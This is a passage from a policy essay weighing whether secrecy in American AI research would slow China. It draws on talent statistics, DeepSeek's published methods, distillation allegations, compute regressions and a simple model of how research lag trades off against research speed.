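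LeCun suspects that the restrictions will come anyway. *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November LeCun accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers so that governments would outlaw open models. Anthropic says it never sought a ban, but Amodei does want stronger safety testing for all models, open and closed. If open models could not pass a test, the effect would be much the same as a ban.

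### What keeps scientists in America

Universities and scientific societies usually defend openness by arguing that it attracts good researchers. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence, made this case in a 2019 report on research security. The group found real problems with undisclosed foreign ties, but recommended that the government keep the Reagan-era presumption of open research and continue to welcome foreign scientists. LeCun applies the argument to companies, saying that an employer that forbids scientists to discuss their work will struggle to hire good ones.

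The best-known figures come from MacroPolo, a think tank that traced authors at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. It counted roughly the top fifth of authors as leading researchers and defined their country of origin as the one where they earned their first degree.

| Share of leading AI researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 42% |
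| Work in China | 11% | 28% |

In 2022, people with Chinese first degrees made up 38% of the leading researchers at American institutions, slightly more than those with American first degrees. A strict bar on Chinese nationals would therefore shrink the American workforce before it affected China's, although some of these researchers have since become US citizens or permanent residents.

Most of those who came have also stayed. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found in 2025 that, of 100 leading Chinese researchers working at American universities or companies in 2019, 87 still were. The warning signs concern people who have not come yet. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 estimated that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017, with most of the fall in the latest year. Researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution found that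 more than half of the people behind DeepSeek's main papers had never studied or worked outside China.

These numbers are much weaker evidence about publishing. Between 2019 and 2025 the frontier labs stopped explaining how they train their best models, but 87 of Carnegie's 100 researchers stayed in the country. When Zuckerberg announced his superintelligence lab in 2025, he named 11 new recruits. All were immigrants, seven of them born in China, and several came from OpenAI, which already published very little about its models. Meta was reportedly offering some researchers more than $100 million and enormous amounts of compute. LeCun's departure that year doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy either. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he left because Meta had shifted its focus to catching up on language models and because his project suited industrial customers that Meta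 does not serve.

The recent fall in arrivals may owe more to visa policy than to the labs' decisions about publishing. In May 2025 the State Department said it would aggressively revoke Chinese students' visas, and in September the president put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which many technology workers use.

A survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023, comes closer to isolating the effect of suspicion. It followed the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against research theft that ran from 2018 to 2022. Among respondents, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. The survey suggests that investigations and nationality rules can drive away researchers who would otherwise stay for good pay. However, it covered all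 fields, not just AI, and many people who consider leaving never go.

So the talent argument is a strong objection to barring people, but not to asking well-paid engineers to keep secrets. It has more force for universities, which can't match the labs' salaries or compute and where a young scientist's career depends on published papers.

### Two attempts to shut people out

In March 2026 the foundation that runs NeurIPS announced that it would not accept papers from institutions under US sanctions, which shut out the chipmaker SMIC and Huawei, a former sponsor. The foundation said it was complying with American law. China's largest association of scientists and engineers responded by boycotting the conference, Reuters reported. The association stopped taking applications for travel funding, redirected the money to other meetings, and said its funding programmes would no longer count NeurIPS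 papers as research output. The foundation withdrew the broad ban within days.

The episode shows that China can retaliate quickly, because its researchers supply so many of the papers. It also shows that a rule of this kind protects little. When Huawei submits a paper to NeurIPS, American reviewers see Huawei's ideas, and Huawei's staff could have read the American papers online whether or not the conference accepted their own. But the rule did not last long enough to show whether Chinese scientists would really have stayed away.

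The Commerce Department went further in June, when it ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including its own employees, access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department and the National Security Council, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Forlini wrote that the administration had effectively forced the models off the market, presumably because a company with a public product has no quick way to check every user's citizenship. The department lifted the order on 30 June.

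At a trade fair in Paris, LeCun compared the order to banning the printing press, as TechCentral.ie reported in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). The order was an odd target for a defence of open research, because Fable and Mythos were both closed models and it did not restrict papers or published weights. The government's stated reason was security flaws, so the order is also poor evidence about keeping discoveries from China. It does show that the government can impose a nationality bar on an AI company almost overnight, and that the bar applies to a British engineer in San Francisco as much as to a Chinese one. The order lasted less than three weeks, which is too short to tell whether anyone would have quit over it.

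### The encryption precedent

Supporters of openness often cite the encryption controls of the 1990s. American companies needed a licence to export strong encryption, so they sold weakened versions abroad, typically with 40-bit keys. Such a key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke one in eight days with borrowed workstations. Foreign firms met the demand for stronger encryption, and by 1999 a team at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The weakened encryption also remained in American software, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using it.

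The comparison with encryption works fairly well for open weights, because a customer who can't get an American model can download Kimi K3, but it works badly for training methods. A few programmers with ordinary computers could write strong encryption from published mathematics, whereas a lab that learns a new way to train models still needs thousands of advanced chips, which the United States controls. Encryption also mostly protects its users, while a capable model can help an attacker as readily as a defender. And the encryption export rules tried to restrict knowledge that was already public, which is much harder than keeping a new discovery secret.

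Governments have been able to keep their own research secret for a while, which is easier than restricting open research. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals agency GCHQ, devised a practical form of public-key encryption in 1973, and the agency kept it secret until 1997. Three researchers at MIT independently found the same method in 1977 and published it, and GCHQ made almost no use of its four-year lead.

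## How much would secrecy deny China?

How much secrecy could deny China depends on how much of a leading model's ability comes from methods and how much from chips. Three MIT researchers, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, tried to measure this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026). They collected training compute and MMLU-Pro scores for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

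Their regression predicts a model's score from its training compute, then adjusts for when the model came out (progress shared by the whole field) and who made it (the company's "secret sauce"), and treats whatever remains as specific to the model. They convert these adjustments into equivalent amounts of compute. Ten times more compute multiplies a model's odds of answering correctly by about 2.2. Shared progress between early 2023 and late 2024 improved scores as much as 7.5 times more compute would have. That is slightly more than half an order of magnitude a year, close to Aschenbrenner's estimate and to the three- or fourfold annual gains that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects from other researchers.

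At the frontier, though, compute explains 80–90% of performance. GPT-4.5, the best model in the late data, used about 5,000 times as much training compute as Llama 2 70B, the best in the early data. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to keep a lead without better access to compute.

This is a good argument for chip controls but a weaker one against secrecy than it seems. A method that doubles efficiency is minor beside a 5,000-fold rise in compute, but it matters a great deal when the American advantage over China in compute is nearer five to one. The regression's company effects imply that OpenAI gets about 4.6 times as much out of its compute as DeepSeek does. The estimate for OpenAI is so imprecise that there may be no real difference, but in 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, guessed that weaker methods and data forced the best Chinese labs to use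 about four times as much compute for the same result.

The company effects also include much besides secrets. Some developers of small models appear up to 61 times more efficient than others, with Microsoft and Nvidia at the top. But Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text written by larger models, and Nvidia made its Minitron models by shrinking and distilling bigger ones. The regression counts only the small model's own training compute, so some of the apparent efficiency comes from the larger models. Both companies published a good deal about these methods.

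Better data may explain more of the progress than better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of yearly public recipes and yearly public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. The models used hundreds of millions of times less compute than GPT-4.5, and Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may matter less at large scale. They also think the main value of better recipes was to make huge training runs possible, which a measure of efficiency does not capture.

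Mertens and colleagues had to rely on outside estimates of compute for the closed models, although their main results hold without those estimates. More seriously, they left out reasoning models because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. When they added the ten reasoning models they had, frontier progress depended somewhat less on scale.

### The jump of 2026

In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before later training teaches it to reason or follow instructions. He acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that publishing it would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

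*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the AI evaluation group METR, analyses loss figures for 13 models tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times faster.

That could mean better algorithms, but more compute or better data would also lower the loss, and OpenAI did not publish how much compute each model used. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help separate scale from efficiency. The measurements may also be unreliable, since the sample of code is small. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that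 the curve's shape is an artefact, though the blogger doubts it.

LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with a lot of unused compute available. If so, the pace of discovery did not rise sevenfold. But this account would still support Aschenbrenner's argument, because private improvements would have piled up inside a lab and then produced a large jump.

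Loss also doesn't measure what models learn after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149 (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the same point about loss. So neither the MIT regression nor the loss curve captures the most valuable new method of recent years. How quickly Chinese labs matched that method is better evidence about the effect of secrecy than either.

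### What DeepSeek borrowed and what it invented

DeepSeek started from open American work. DeepSeek LLM, one of its first language models, came out in November 2023 and largely followed the design of Meta's Llama, which was a Transformer. Its later models activate only part of the network for each word, an approach Google researchers published in 2017. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 and traces them to the papers that introduced them. American secrecy in 2017 might have denied China a lot, but nobody can withdraw papers that are already public.

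DeepSeek also made important inventions of its own, including two it published in 2024. Multi-head latent attention compresses the record of earlier text that a model holds in memory, which makes the model cheaper to run. Group relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model attempt each problem several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. It does not need the second large model that earlier methods used to judge the attempts.

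These and other techniques greatly reduced the chip time needed to train DeepSeek-V3. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reports that it took 2.8 million hours, while Llama 3.1 405B, which was no better, took 30.8 million hours on superior chips. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, and it leaves out the experiments that came before the final run. Liang said that the bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been.

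Barnett's results cast some doubt on Anthropic's argument that a country short of chips will also discover fewer methods. He found that a cap on compute alone was unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, but that among the innovations that did use significant compute, the amount needed doubled every year. Epoch AI is closer to Anthropic's view, pointing out that labs spend most of their compute on experiments, and that OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

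Few of DeepSeek's researchers could have brought secrets back from America. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), Johnston and Zegart found that 24% of the contributors to its first five papers had ever had an American affiliation, and that 63% of those had spent only a year in the country. Their Hoover Institution update in June 2026 found that 80 of 356 authors had American ties. These 80 were the most cited people in the group, so American training probably had an influence out of proportion to their number. But ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven of DeepSeek's main papers had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions.

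### Four months after o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. It did not publish the method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to keep competitors from training on it. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed its own reasoning model that November and released R1 in January 2025, about four months after o1 appeared. R1 matched o1's performance, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* presumes that it cost a fraction as much to develop. DeepSeek then published its training method in detail, so American academics learned how to build a reasoning model by reading DeepSeek's paper.

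OpenAI had said publicly that o1 relied on reinforcement learning and improved with more training and more time to think. That this approach worked may have been the most useful thing to know. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which many runners managed once somebody had shown it was possible. It also cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months with limited public information.

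Reuters reported in November 2023, 14 months before DeepSeek released R1, that OpenAI had an internal project on reasoning called Q*. OpenAI therefore gained more time by saying nothing about the work than by hiding the method after release, but a company can stay silent only until it wants to sell the product.

### Copying without papers

Chinese companies have also learned directly from American products. Early in 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, reported that the alleged distillation involved more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million interactions. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of those interactions to DeepSeek and most of the rest to MiniMax. OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek of distillation. DeepSeek says it did not train R1 on reasoning copied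 from OpenAI's models, although the web pages used for its base model may have contained text generated by those models.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation could make a lab's compute go several times further, but probably not ten times. Distillation requires only a modest amount of text. Researchers have distilled R1 with about 4 billion tokens (pieces of words), and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. But smaller models learn less of what the teacher model can do, and a lab that wants strong reasoning across many tasks still has to run large-scale reinforcement learning itself.

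Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told senators that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up. She thinks Chinese scientists are innovative and that policy should not assume their progress comes only from theft. She also pointed to the theft of training data. Two weeks before she testified, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American labs. If Patel and Han are right about the value of data, a theft like that could matter more than many published papers.

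Epoch AI notes that even a lab that fully understood a rival's new model on the day of its release might need three months to train its own, while the rival kept improving. Copying has not freed Chinese companies from doing their own research either. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. American labs copy too, particularly from research that Chinese companies publish.

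### How lag and speed trade off

All these routes suggest that secrecy delays China but seldom shuts it out. The current delay is short. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* judged that the gap in performance between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". In March 2026 the top American model on Arena, a site where users pick the better of two answers, scored 1,503 and Alibaba's best scored 1,449, so users would prefer the American answer about 58% of the time. These votes are weak evidence about the hardest tasks, where American labs may be further ahead.

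A simple model, which is only an illustration, shows what a longer delay might be worth. Suppose American methods raise compute efficiency by half an order of magnitude a year, and every advance reaches China after a fixed lag. China's methods are then always as good as America's were one lag ago. Secrecy lengthens the lag but also slows research, so it widens the gap only if:

new lag × remaining speed > old lag

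If China lags by six months, the American lead in methods is worth about 1.8 times as much compute. If secrecy stretches the lag to nine months but slows American research by 10%, the lead equals 8.1 months of research at the former speed and is worth about 2.2 times as much compute. With a nine-month lag, secrecy would widen the lead as long as research stayed above two-thirds of its former speed.

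The last three rows of the table add Chinese inventions. They assume that China discovers methods American labs don't have, worth a fifth of an order of magnitude a year, and that American labs adopt them as soon as they are public.

| Case | American lead in methods | Gain in American compute efficiency over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 6-month lag, full speed | 1.8 times | 10 times |
| 9-month lag, 10% slower | 2.2 times | 7.9 times |
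| 9-month lag, 40% slower | 1.7 times | 4.0 times |
| 10% slower, but China finds half the advances itself within 6 months | 1.9 times | 7.9 times |
| 6-month lag, full speed, China publishes its inventions | 1.8 times | 25 times |
| 9-month lag, 10% slower, China still publishes | 2.2 times | 20 times |
| 9-month lag, 10% slower, China keeps its inventions back for 9 months | 1.5 times | 14 times |

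A longer lag widens the lead once, while the loss from slower research grows every year. At 90% speed, American progress is 10% lower in orders of magnitude, so efficiency rises 7.9-fold in two years instead of tenfold, and 63-fold in four years instead of a hundredfold. A hawk who cares only about the ratio between the two countries can accept that loss, but someone who wants better medicines or cheaper software sooner may not.

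China's response matters more than the small slowdown. If China keeps publishing, American secrecy still widens the lead. If China holds back its own inventions for nine months, the lead shrinks to 1.5 times, less than if the United States had done nothing. That result depends on how much China invents. At half the assumed rate of invention, the lead would be about 1.8 times, the same as at the start.

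Nobody has measured how much a new restriction would lengthen China's lag. Limiting academic papers would probably do little to delay China's access to frontier training methods, because the labs already keep those private. Better security could add a longer delay if China is stealing methods today, but outsiders don't know how much it steals.

### If China closes too

In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, Liang explained why DeepSeek publishes. He said that the protection a company gets from closed technology is temporary, and that even OpenAI's secrecy could not stop others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek's real advantage was a team that kept learning, and that the company lost nothing by publishing while it earned respect and attracted engineers. An American restriction would not remove these reasons, so DeepSeek might well keep publishing.

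The Chinese government has its own reasons for favouring openness. Free models spread Chinese technology abroad, and in August 2025 the State Council encouraged universities to count open-source contributions towards students' credits and lecturers' evaluations. That November, Xi Jinping proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and called for AI to be a public good for all countries. But Beijing has also restricted technology it considers valuable. In 2020, while Washington was trying to force the sale of TikTok, it added recommendation algorithms to its list of controlled exports. Proposals for Chinese export controls on AI followed in October 2026. If such controls covered model weights or training methods, they could end much of the present openness.

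American universities and start-ups would lose the most, since they rely on downloadable Chinese models and on papers that explain how to train them. The frontier labs would lose less, though they also read the papers. The median DeepSeek author's citations rose from 249 to 681 in a year, which Johnston and Zegart attribute partly to how quickly the field absorbed the company's work.

Washington would also find it harder to track China's progress if Chinese labs stopped publishing. When DeepSeek publishes a paper and a model's weights, American researchers can test the model, estimate what it cost and check for signs of distillation. Without such releases, the US government would have to rely more on spies and on whatever products the companies chose to sell.
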